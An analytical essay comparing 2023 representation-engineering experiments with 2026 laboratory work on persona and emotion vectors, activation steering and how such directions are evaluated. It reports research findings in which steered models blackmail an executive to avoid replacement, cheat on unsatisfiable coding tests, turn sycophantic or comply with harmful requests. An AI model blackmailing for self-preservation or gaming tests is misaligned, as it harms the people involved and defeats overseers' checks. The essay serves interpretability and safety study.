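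Technical difficulty probably doesn't explain the gap, because the automated pipeline needs only a clear definition of the trait. Showing that a power-seeking vector works would be harder. Sycophancy is visible in a single reply, whereas power-seeking usually takes a series of actions with consequences. Even over 30 games, the effects in the MACHIAVELLI results were small and ambiguous.

It is also unclear whether any deployed product uses trait steering. In January 2026, Lu and colleagues described "productionizing" activation capping as an open challenge and listed preventative steering among the alternatives still to explore. They had tested capping only on open models, and Anthropic released it to the public as a research demonstration with Neuronpedia, a platform for examining language models' internals. Google runs probes in production in Gemini, but they detect misuse and don't steer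 the model.

Published accounts of how companies give their models a character describe training rather than steering. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* calls character training the core method for leading models. Amanda Askell of Anthropic has explained that Claude writes questions relevant to a desired trait, answers them, and ranks its answers by how well they express the trait. Training on the preferred answers then adjusts the model's weights, which doesn't require finding a concept direction.

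Outsiders would have trouble detecting some kinds of steering. An added vector or a cap has to be present whenever the model runs, so anyone with access to the running system could find it. But preventative steering leaves no separate component in the finished model, and neither does LoRRA once a developer merges its adapters into the weights.

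## Emotion directions in 2023 and 2026

Emotion allows the closest comparison between *Representation Engineering* and Anthropic's research, because both teams looked for emotion directions. Zou and colleagues covered emotion in a short section in October 2023, and Sofroniew and colleagues wrote a long paper about it in April 2026.

### Six emotions in LLaMA-2-Chat

Zou and colleagues wanted to explain the early behaviour of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which users had found neurotic and passive-aggressive. They used the six emotions that the psychologist Paul Ekman identified as basic: happiness, sadness, anger, fear, surprise and disgust. GPT-4 wrote over 1,200 short scenarios in the second person, without keywords that would reveal the emotion. In a scenario for fear, for example, "you" might hear footsteps downstairs in a house that should be empty.

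The researchers ran the scenarios through LLaMA-2-Chat-13B and plotted the activations with t-SNE, which places similar vectors close together in two dimensions. Clusters for the six emotions formed gradually across the layers, and mixtures such as happiness with sadness formed separate clusters. Since t-SNE can make groups look more distinct than they are, the plot is only preliminary evidence. The researchers then applied LAT to the same scenarios, using a prompt template about emotion, and obtained a reading vector for each emotion. They describe these vectors as highly effective at classifying new scenarios.

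Zou and colleagues steered the model by adding the emotion vectors at the layers where reading worked best. The chatbot's tone changed to match the emotion, and some replies had the gushing style and emojis of the reported Bing conversations. Adding happiness also made the model much more likely to comply with harmful requests, but adding sadness did not. They connect this with psychological research in which people in a good mood comply more readily.

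The sadness result is weak evidence, because the unsteered model already refused the requests and sadness could not have lowered its compliance. A happiness vector may also contain eagerness to please, which often accompanies cheerful text. The experiment therefore shows that the vector affects refusal, but not that happiness causes the effect.

### From stories to emotion vectors

For each of their 171 emotion words, Sofroniew and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 12 stories on each of 100 topics, such as a delayed flight or a neighbour's new fence, for a total of 205,200 stories. They instructed the model to write in the first or third person about a character who feels the emotion, without using the emotion's name or its direct synonyms. The story had to convey the feeling through actions, bodily sensations, dialogue, thoughts and setting. In one story for "nervous", a student paces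 outside a coach's office with sweaty palms. The researchers manually checked ten stories for each of thirty emotions.

The same model then read the stories while the researchers recorded its activations. They averaged over the tokens of each story from the 50th onwards, by which point the emotion should be apparent, and then over all the stories for one emotion. If āₑ is the result for emotion e, the emotion vector is

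vₑ = āₑ − (1/171) Σⱼ āⱼ

The second term is the average over all the emotions, so each vector contrasts one emotion with the whole set, whereas a persona vector contrasts a trait with its opposite. Anything that all the stories share cancels out, including that they are about people with strong feelings. The 171 vectors add up to zero, so no activation can score positively on all of them. A high score for "sad" means a text resembles the sad stories more than the average emotional story.

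Unrelated features of a text sometimes influenced the scores. To correct for this, the researchers had a model write dialogues with no emotional content at all, about programming, factual questions and similar matters. They applied PCA to the activations on these dialogues and kept the leading components u₁, u₂ and so on, until together these explained half the variance. They then removed those components from every emotion vector:

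vₑ′ = vₑ − Σₖ (uₖᵀvₑ)uₖ

For example, if neutral text varied mainly along the third coordinate, the correction would turn (3, 4, 1) into (3, 4, 0). Anthropic's researchers reasoned that variation within unemotional text is unlikely to be about emotion. The correction reduced some of the fluctuation from one token to the next, but the main findings held without it. They used PCA to find components to discard, whereas LAT uses it to find the leading component and keeps it.

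### Emotion or vocabulary

Both teams kept emotion words out of their texts so that the directions would not simply detect those words. *World Properties without World Models* (2026), a critique of conclusions drawn from such probes, argues that this precaution is weaker than it looks. One of Anthropic's stories for "desperate", about a man who faces arrest and has lost his job and his wife, omits the word but contains many words that usually occur near it.

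*World Properties without World Models* tests this with static word vectors, which represent a word the same way in every context. Averages of these vectors could also identify the emotion in new stories on unfamiliar topics. Directions computed from stories did better, by 0.04 to 0.13 in AUROC, so they contain information that the averages lack. Anthropic has not released its full set of stories, so the test applies to the procedure, not to Claude's own results. The objection is at least as serious for the 2023 scenarios, which relied on the same precaution.

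Sofroniew and colleagues have better evidence from prompts that barely differ in wording. In one example, a user reports taking a dose of Tylenol, a common painkiller, and only the number changes. They report that as the dose becomes life-threatening, the score for "afraid" just before the reply rises and the score for "calm" falls. When the user instead feels great and asks for more, the "terrified" score is still higher for 8,000 mg than for 1,000 mg, mainly in the later layers. Word associations can hardly explain this, because the cheerful words are the same in both prompts. The later layers also distinguished "feeling" an emotion from "not feeling" it.

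### The arrangement of emotions and its replications

Sofroniew and colleagues also applied PCA to the 171 emotion vectors to see how they were arranged. The first component explained 26% of the variance and ran from fear and panic to joy and optimism. The second explained 15% and separated serene states from agitated ones. Psychologists call these two dimensions valence (how pleasant an emotion is) and arousal (how intense it is). For 45 emotions that people had rated in an earlier study, the first component correlated with valence at 0.81 and the second with arousal at 0.66.

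Outsiders cannot repeat this on Claude because its activations are not public, and the blog post *Reproducing Emotion Vector Part I* notes that Anthropic did not release its code. They can try the procedure on open models. Hollowell (2026), in *The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning*, compared six versions of Google's Gemma 2, covering three sizes with and without training to follow instructions. The first component's correlation with human valence ratings was between 0.71 and 0.78 in all six. Hollowell had earlier replicated the arrangement on the largest model without that training. The accompanying data page, *Gemma Emotion Vectors*, describes a procedure that closely matches Anthropic's, again with 205,200 stories by Claude Sonnet 4.5.

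van der Ben, Baur and colleagues, in *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026), tested two smaller open models, Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B, on two sets of model-written text. The correlations with valence peaked at 0.76 and 0.83. Those are the best values from any layer, which flatters the comparison with Claude a little, and the models also differed in how the valence dimension emerged.

The replications are sound, but they confirm a modest finding. Sofroniew and colleagues did not find the arrangement surprising, and expected that a simple model of word or text similarity might produce a similar one. The Gemma 2 results support their view that a model acquires this structure in its initial training, before it learns to be an assistant. They do not show whether the vectors influence behaviour.

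### Whose emotion the vectors represent

Zou and colleagues designed their scenarios to provoke "the model's experience" of each emotion. When steering changed the chatbot's tone, they concluded that the model tracks its own emotional responses. The experiment doesn't show this, because a vector for cheerful writing would change the tone in the same way even if it didn't represent the model's own emotions.

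Sofroniew and colleagues wrote eight prompts in which the user's feelings differ from those expected in the reply, such as one from a user who is nervous about AI. Emotion scores at the end of the user's message had a correlation of only 0.11 with those at the colon that introduces the assistant's reply. The scores at the colon predicted the emotional content of the reply better (0.87) than the scores from the user's message did (0.59).

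The researchers then computed new vectors from dialogues in which each speaker had a randomly assigned emotion. The model used one set of directions for the current speaker's emotion and a nearly perpendicular set for the other speaker's. Replacing "Human" and "Assistant" with "Person 1" and "Person 2" gave much the same directions. The original vectors, which came from stories, were closer to the set for the current speaker. A high "sad" score on the assistant's turn therefore suggests sadness in what the assistant is saying, but the same vector would also respond to a sad user or a sad character in a novel.

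The researchers also looked for a lasting emotional state that would be present at every token, even when a speaker hid it. A classifier trained on dialogues identified the right emotion out of 15 in 71% to 83% of cases under four of five conditions, and in 39% under the fifth. Chance would give 7%. But in ordinary documents, the passages it responded to most strongly had little discernible emotional content. The researchers suspect that the classifier had learned peculiarities of the training dialogues, though they acknowledge that a lasting state could exist in a form their methods would miss.

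### Effects on preferences

To measure the model's preferences, the researchers asked it to choose between every pair of 64 activities, which ranged from being trusted with something important to defrauding elderly people. They converted the choices into Elo scores, which are also used to rate chess players. Activities that activated the "blissful" vector more strongly tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.71), and those that activated the "hostile" vector more strongly tended to score lower (−0.74).

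Steering gave evidence that emotion vectors causally affect the model's preferences. The researchers added an emotion vector while the model read half of the activities and left the other half unsteered. "Blissful" raised the scores of the steered activities by 212 points on average, and "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the usual chess scale, a gain of 212 points would raise the chance of winning an even contest from 50% to about 77%. Across the 35 vectors they tried, those more closely correlated with preference also had larger effects (r = 0.85).

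These effects come from very strong steering, with vectors half as long as a typical activation. In a separate test, the researchers steered the model the same way and asked it to describe defrauding elderly people. With "blissful" at a strength of 0.3, it called the activity delightful and offered to help. At 0.5, the strength used in the preference experiment, it no longer mentioned fraud and talked about brightening someone's day. The model may therefore have chosen some activities because it had lost track of what they were. Sofroniew and colleagues concede that strong steering can degrade the model's perception of its input. The reply at 0.3 is only one sample, but it resembles what Zou and colleagues saw when they added a happiness direction to LLaMA-2-Chat.

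### Blackmail, cheating and sycophancy

In the blackmail test, the model played an email assistant called Alex. It learned from company emails that another system would soon replace it and that the executive in charge was having an affair. Anthropic used an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 because the released version recognised the test so readily that it didn't blackmail anyone. In another test, the model had to write code that summed a list of numbers within an impossibly short time limit. It could pass only by exploiting a pattern in the test data, which is a form of reward hacking.

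The table shows the percentage of runs in which the model misbehaved. At a strength of 0.05, the added vector was 5% as long as a typical activation. This is a tenth of the strength used in the preference experiment.

| Steering at strength 0.05 | Blackmail, one scenario | Cheating, summation task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22 | 30 |
| Towards "desperate" | 72 | 100 |
| Away from "calm" | 66 | 100 |
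| Towards "calm" | 0 | 0 |
| Away from "desperate" | 0 | 0 |

Across seven coding tasks with unsatisfiable tests, the rate of cheating rose from about 5% to about 70% as the steering strength for "desperate" increased from −0.1 to 0.1. The output did not always reveal the cause. Steering away from "calm" produced outbursts in capital letters, but when the model was steered towards "desperate" in the summation example, its reasoning showed no clear sign of emotion.

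The "happy" and "sad" vectors both reduced blackmail, so neither disturbing the model nor giving it an unpleasant mood is enough alone to explain the increase. Reducing "nervous" increased blackmail, apparently because the model had fewer moral reservations. "Angry" increased it at low strength. At high strength, the model told the entire company about the affair instead of using it as leverage. This did not count as blackmail, so the blackmail rate can fall while the behaviour gets worse.

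*Do bots feel bad?* (2026), a philosophical assessment of such evidence, examines how far the "valence" dimension plays the functional role of valence. The preference results suggest that it partly does, because vectors for pleasant emotions were generally the ones associated with preferred activities. The blackmail results give less support, since "happy" and "sad" had the same effect. The "desperate" vector comes from stories whose characters often act rashly, so it may represent what desperate characters do as much as what they feel, though the difference may matter little for predicting behaviour.

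Sycophancy is the behaviour closest to what the 2023 paper measured. Steering towards "happy", "loving" or "calm" made Claude more sycophantic, and steering away from them made it needlessly harsh. When a user claimed that their paintings foretold the future, the unsteered model politely disagreed, but the model steered towards "loving" praised the user's gift. *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that steering along valence and arousal changed both sycophancy and refusals. The link between pleasant emotions and sycophancy therefore seems to exist in more than one model. Steering towards "calm" also reduced blackmail, but the increase in sycophancy complicates its use as a remedy.

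### The two studies line by line

| | Zou and colleagues, 2023 | Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Emotions | Six, from Ekman | 171 words |
| Stimuli | Over 1,200 second-person scenarios by GPT-4 | 205,200 stories by the model under study |
| Emotion words in the stimuli | Excluded | Excluded |
| Whose emotion | Intended to be the model's own | A character's; in dialogue, mainly the current speaker's |
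| Extraction | LAT with an emotion template | Average for one emotion minus the average for all, with neutral variation removed |
| Tests of reading | Clusters and classification of scenarios | Varied documents, changed numbers, human ratings, separate speakers |
| Tests of steering | Tone and compliance | Preferences, blackmail, cheating and sycophancy |
| Claim about feeling | None | None, but the model has "functional emotions" |

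Neither team claims that its model feels anything. Zou and colleagues write that they are not trying to prove whether the model has emotions or experiences them as people do, though they also refer loosely to its "moods". Sofroniew and colleagues are more careful. They define "functional emotions" as expression and behaviour modelled on those of an emotional person and driven by internal representations of emotion concepts, and they say these do not imply subjective experience. They also list differences from human emotion: the model has no body, the vectors apply equally to every character, and the team found no state that lasts through a conversation. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) agrees that the strongest evidence concerns emotion concepts, not complete artificial emotions.

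Sofroniew and colleagues credit the 2023 emotion experiments as an earlier finding, not as the source of their prompts or calculation, so the citation does not document borrowing. They do mention a specific result, that steering could adjust refusal rates, which must refer to the test of compliance.

The similarity that most suggests inheritance is that both teams had a language model write short texts that evoke an emotion without naming it. But anyone who wanted to avoid finding a direction that only detects the emotion word would think of the same rule, and the texts differ in grammatical person, length and purpose. The rule therefore counts as a common choice rather than an inherited one, as does steering by adding a vector. The 2026 extraction method shows no trace of LAT, because it doesn't use a question about the concept, take differences between pairs, or use a principal component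 as the direction.

The paper documents other sources for its behavioural tests. The blackmail scenario comes from work by Lynch and colleagues on misbehaviour in simulated companies, and the sycophancy questions from the system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5. According to the paper's statement of contributions, preliminary investigations by three of its authors, William Saunders, Jack Lindsey and Isaac Kauvar, inspired the project. The paper does not record what prompted those investigations, so the 2023 experiments could still have played a part.

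## How the directions are evaluated

Sofroniew and colleagues first showed that their emotion vectors tracked the model's preferences, then steered along the vectors to see whether the preferences changed. Zou and colleagues had proposed a longer series of tests in 2023: correlation, manipulation, termination and recovery. They likened termination to lesion studies in neuroscience, which examine what an animal or person can no longer do after damage to part of the brain. They likened recovery to rescue experiments in genetics, in which researchers restore a missing gene and check whether the normal trait returns.

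### What each test can establish

A correlation test measures how well a direction predicts a concept, ideally on texts unlike those used to find it. Success shows that the activations contain information about the concept, but the model may never use that information.

In a manipulation test, researchers strengthen or suppress activity along the direction and compare the model's behaviour with a baseline. A change shows that the direction can influence the model, but not that the model normally relies on it, because a large added vector can push activations to values they would never otherwise reach.

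In a termination test, researchers remove the activity along a direction and measure how much the model's performance falls. A large fall suggests that the model needs that activity. But performance can stay high even if the model normally uses the direction, because other parts of the model may compensate for the loss. Removing almost anything may also lower performance somewhat, so researchers should compare the fall with the effect of removing a random direction.

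In a recovery test, they remove the concept completely, restore only the activity they have identified, and see whether performance returns. If it does, that activity is sufficient. The test is easy to get wrong. Suppose researchers remove the component of an activation R along a direction v of length one, then put the same component back:

R′ = R − (Rᵀv)v

R′ + (Rᵀv)v = R

Removing a direction from an activation and then restoring it gives back the original activation, so performance has to recover no matter what the direction represents. A useful recovery test must remove more than it restores, for example by removing ten directions related to honesty and putting back one. This difficulty may be why Zou and colleagues describe the test but don't run it in their main experiments, which they say consist mostly of correlation and manipulation.

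### Why prediction is not enough

Zou and colleagues ran three of the four tests when they compared five ways of computing a utility direction in LLaMA-2-Chat-13B. For correlation, they checked how well each direction classified new scenarios. For termination, they removed the direction by projection and measured how much accuracy fell.

The manipulation test used 250 scenarios, each cut off in the middle. The model continued each one twice for 40 tokens, steered once towards high utility and once towards low. If a scenario broke off after "I opened the letter from my landlord and", one continuation might describe a refund and the other an eviction. A sentiment classifier, which rates how positive a text is, scored both continuations. The direction succeeded if the continuation steered towards high utility scored higher.

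A simple example shows how the logistic regression direction could predict utility best but steer the model least. Suppose happy and unhappy scenarios differ by 1 on one coordinate, which has a variance of 0.1, and by 3 on another, which has a variance of 9. If the variation on the two coordinates is independent and bell-shaped, a classifier weights each coordinate roughly by its difference divided by its variance. This gives (10, 0.33), with most of the weight on the first coordinate because it separates the scenarios more cleanly. The mean difference is (1, 3). If later layers use only the second coordinate, a classifier direction of length one moves that coordinate by 0.03, whereas a mean difference direction of the same length moves it by 0.95.

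Two tests can also be too few, since the direction computed from "Love" and "Hate" did well on the first two and failed only the termination test.

The manipulation test was fairly lenient. It used sentiment as a stand-in for utility, so a direction for cheerful wording would pass. The researchers also compared the two steered continuations with each other and not with an unsteered one, so the score can't show whether steering both raised and lowered sentiment or did only one of these.

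Another of their experiments tested whether separate directions fit together. Risk is the expected size of a loss:

Risk(s, a) = E[max(0, −U(s′))]

Here s is a situation, a is an action, s′ is a possible consequence and U is its utility. Only negative utilities count toward the risk, so if the possible consequences have utilities of 2, −1 and −10, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the risk is 0.3 × 1 + 0.2 × 10 = 2.3. The researchers had Vicuna-33B write the five most plausible consequences of each action, then calculated the risk using LLaMA-2-Chat-13B's probability and utility directions. After a logarithmic adjustment, the results correlated with readings from a separate risk direction, most clearly in the earlier layers. This test is more demanding than classifying scenarios, but the directions could also pass it if they all partly measured how bad a scenario sounds.

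Their best-controlled steering test concerned memorised text. They computed one direction by contrasting famous quotations with quotations invented by GPT-4, and another from the openings of famous and invented literary works. Each direction also distinguished famous from invented text of the other kind. That alone doesn't show that the directions detect memorisation, because both could be detecting GPT-4's style. The researchers then gave LLaMA-2-13B the beginnings of more than 100 famous quotations not used to compute the directions.

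| Change to the activations | Exact completions, quotation direction (%) | Exact completions, literary direction (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89.3 | 89.3 |
| Add a shuffled version of the vector | 85.4 | 87.4 |
| Add the vector | 81.6 | 84.5 |
| Subtract the vector | 47.6 | 37.9 |

Shuffling the numbers in a vector preserves its length but usually changes its direction a lot. The shuffled vectors had only a small effect, so the large fall did not come simply from disturbing the model. The researchers also asked the model for the dates of historical events, and accuracy fell only from 97.2% to 96.2%. Similar checks would have made the utility experiment more convincing.

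### The tests in laboratory work

The table applies the four-test scheme to the five laboratory works, with the 2023 paper for comparison. A test marked "not found" may still appear in an appendix or in unpublished work.

| Work | Correlation | Manipulation | Termination | Recovery | Further tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zou and colleagues | Shown | Shown | Shown for utility | Not found | Knowledge check under steering |
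| Anthropic's sleeper-agent post | Shown | Not found | Not found | Not found | Not found |
| Wang and colleagues, OpenAI | Shown | Shown | Not found | Not found | Activity before and after training |
| Persona vectors | Shown | Shown | Not found | Not found | Model judges, general knowledge under steering, effects of training |
| Lu and colleagues | Shown | Shown | Not found | Not found | Model judges, capability benchmarks, multi-turn conversations |
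| Sofroniew and colleagues | Shown | Shown | Not found | Not found | Multi-turn conversations, activity before and after training |

Steering away from a trait counts here as manipulation rather than removal, because subtracting a vector lowers the score without removing the direction's contribution. The refusal work by Arditi and colleagues, which both 2026 papers cite, gave the laboratories a precedent for removal.

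Activation capping comes closest to a recovery test because it partly restores a score that a jailbreak has lowered. However, a jailbreak changes far more than this score and doesn't completely remove the Assistant character. The experiment therefore suggests that restoring the score is enough to bring back some, but not all, of the normal behaviour.

In the emotion work, unusually, the vectors that correlated most strongly with preferences also changed them most when manipulated. This is consistent with the utility result, because Sofroniew and colleagues compared many emotions using one way of calculating vectors, whereas Zou and colleagues compared several ways for one concept. A strong correlation may be a good guide to which emotion will steer best, but a poor guide to which way of calculating a vector will work best for steering.

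### What the laboratories added

Lu and colleagues used language models to judge whether a steered model was playing another character, which a sentiment classifier can't detect. They chose 50 roles close to the Assistant, such as lawyer and debugger, and combined four system prompts for each with five questions such as "What is your name?", giving 1,000 combinations. As they steered the models away from the Assistant, the judge classified more replies as coming from another character. Qwen tended to invent a human life, Gemma more often took on non-human identities, and Llama did both about equally often. The same kind of direction can therefore have different effects in different models.

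A judge can introduce errors. Lu and colleagues compared their judge of harmful replies with a human evaluator on 200 samples, and the two agreed on 91.6%. That agreement is high enough to support a reduction in harmful replies of nearly 60%, but it is less reassuring for small effects, such as the slight rise in successful jailbreaks when they steered away from the Assistant.

To check whether capping reduced any abilities, the researchers used 541 problems on instruction following, 1,400 on general knowledge, 1,000 on mathematics and 171 on emotional intelligence. They included emotional intelligence because they suspected that capping might weaken "soft skills". To choose the best setting, they added up the percentage changes on the four benchmarks. They also report the separate scores, which are more informative because in a sum, a gain on one benchmark can offset a loss on another.

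Their multi-turn tests covered coding, writing, therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. For each subject, they ran 100 conversations of up to 15 turns with another language model playing the user, and repeated the experiment with three different models in that role. Coding and writing kept the tested models near the Assistant, while therapy-like and philosophical conversations moved them away.

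Lu and colleagues call this movement "persona drift", but their analysis suggests that it depends more on the user's latest message than on a gradual build-up. A numerical summary of that message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in the model's next position on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. The movement could also reverse. In one conversation, Qwen played an information broker engaged in insider trading and gave unethical advice. After several ordinary requests for explanations, its score returned to the Assistant range, and it refused a request about obtaining a fake passport in half of the repeated runs.

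The experiment that linked a role-playing first turn to harmful replies in the next was much larger. It paired each of 2,750 first turns with each of 440 harmful questions, for 1.21 million combinations. The first turn's position on the axis explained about 15% to 27% of the variation in harmful replies.

The laboratories also use directions to study training. Lu and colleagues, including Lindsey, who also worked on persona vectors, say that these vectors can detect changes in behaviour caused by fine-tuning. Researchers can go further by comparing training examples along a persona vector before training, which gives them a prediction to check afterwards. Lu and colleagues suggest tracking how training data moves a model through their map of characters, but leave this to future work.

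Sofroniew and colleagues compared Claude Sonnet 4.5 before and after it was trained to be an assistant. The training increased the activity of vectors such as "brooding", "reflective" and "gloomy", and reduced that of "playful", "exuberant" and "spiteful". The changes on neutral prompts correlated strongly with those on emotionally difficult ones (0.90). The comparison measures an effect of training after the fact, and it assumes that each vector means the same thing in both versions of the model, which the researchers think is likely.

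### Reliability across inputs

Independent studies have mostly tested steering with multiple-choice questions. *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) measures the share of "anti-steerable" examples, where steering pushes the answer the wrong way, in each of 40 datasets. How well a behaviour responded to steering was highly correlated between models, and how much the effect varied between examples was correlated more loosely. The difficulty therefore seems to lie partly in the behaviour or the data, so changing models may not solve it.

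Braun looked for signs that would predict unreliable steering, using Llama-2-7B-Chat and 36 of these datasets. One useful sign was directional agreement, the cosine similarity between the activation difference for each training pair and the final steering vector. Take these two sets of differences, in which the first number reflects the intended behaviour:

(1, 0.5), (1, −0.5), (1, −0.5), (1, 0.5)

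(1, 3), (1, −3), (1, −3), (1, 3)

Both sets have the same mean, (1, 0), and so give the same steering vector. In the first set, each pair has a cosine similarity of 0.89 with that vector, and in the second only 0.32. Braun's results suggest that steering would be more reliable for a behaviour whose data looked like the first set. Steering also worked better when the positive and negative examples were well separated along the vector. Researchers can calculate both measures from activations they already have, and use them to identify behaviours that may be hard to steer before running any steering experiment.

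A laboratory that reports only an average or a few successful replies could miss cases where a direction has the opposite of its intended effect, like those in the study of prompt formats and in Im and Li's comparison.

### Side effects and simpler alternatives

Even a vector that reliably changes its target may change other things. Bartoszcze and colleagues connect this risk to superposition, because features that outnumber the dimensions of the activations can't all have perpendicular directions. If v and w are directions for two concepts, adding αv changes the score for w as well:

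(R + αv)ᵀw = Rᵀw + αvᵀw

If both directions have length one and their cosine similarity is 0.3, setting α = 3 raises the score for w by 0.9. Bartoszcze and colleagues add that combining several interventions can have further unintended results, because one may strengthen or cancel another. Interventions along perpendicular directions can still interact, since later layers can combine their effects.

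The laboratories' own results include clear side effects. When Sofroniew and colleagues steered Claude away from "loving" or "calm", it became harsh, which a test of sycophancy alone would have missed. Steered strongly away from "calm", it swore at the user with the prophetic paintings and told them in capital letters to see a psychiatrist. In the 2023 emotion experiment, adding happiness raised compliance with harmful requests from 0% to 100%.

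An extra effect can be wanted or unwanted, depending on the researcher's aim. Zou and colleagues computed a bias direction from examples about race and found that subtracting it also reduced assumptions about gender and occupation. When the model wrote descriptions of patients with the disease sarcoidosis, mentions of Black women fell from 60% to 13%, and mentions of women in general from 97% to 55%. They conclude that the model has a unified representation of bias. The result also shows that a vector computed for one purpose can change something else. The counts don't measure whether the descriptions remained medically sound.

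Braun cites two studies in which steering at high strengths reduced the quality of the model's text, and notes that steering vectors often fail to carry over when the prompt changes.

Prompting may avoid some of this trouble, and in *AxBench* both prompting and fine-tuning steered better than most methods that alter activations. But prompting doesn't always do better, as the TruthfulQA results showed. The two 2026 laboratory papers compare steered or capped models with unmodified ones in their main results. A system prompt telling the model to remain calm or to stay in its assistant role would be a useful additional baseline.

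### Replies on behalf of the laboratories

A defender of concept directions could reply that these failures mostly concern steering, and that monitoring requires only detecting a concept, not controlling the model's behavior. The logistic regression direction from the utility experiment barely steered the model but would have made the best monitor of the five. Lu and colleagues suggest using the score along the Assistant Axis to warn developers when a deployed model is leaving its intended character.

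A monitor needs only a correlation, but the correlation has to hold in the situations that matter. The results in *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* cast doubt on whether it does, for probes as well as for steering. Zou and colleagues argue that a reading method deserves more trust if it also enables control, because the evidence is then causal. Steering can therefore be a useful check on a monitor even if the developer never intends to steer the finished product.

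Another reply is that steering can be less reliable in research than in a product. If adding the "desperate" vector makes blackmail much more common, the vector influences the behaviour, even if it has the opposite effect in some cases. Sofroniew and colleagues claim only that emotion representations are one cause among many. This argument is a fair defence of their experiment, but it wouldn't justify steering a chatbot in every conversation.

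The reliability studies also rely heavily on small, older models and one-word answers, so larger models writing full replies might respond more consistently. *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* found a correlation between models, which is a reason to be cautious about expecting this but does not test it.

### How much of the evaluation came from the 2023 paper

The laboratories have not adopted the four-test scheme. Their work on character and emotion does follow a reading result with a steering demonstration, as *Representation Engineering* does, but this is common and has precedents in work by Kim and colleagues and by Li and colleagues. Even a removal test would be weak evidence of inheritance, because Elazar and colleagues had used one before 2023. A recovery test would be more distinctive, but none of the laboratory works is known to include one.

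The added tests have partial precedents in the 2023 paper. Its check on historical dates resembles a small capability benchmark, and its sentiment classifier does some of what a judge model does. But AI researchers routinely check for lost abilities and use models to grade text. Lu and colleagues also cite other sources for their tests, including a jailbreak dataset by Shah and colleagues and four existing benchmarks.
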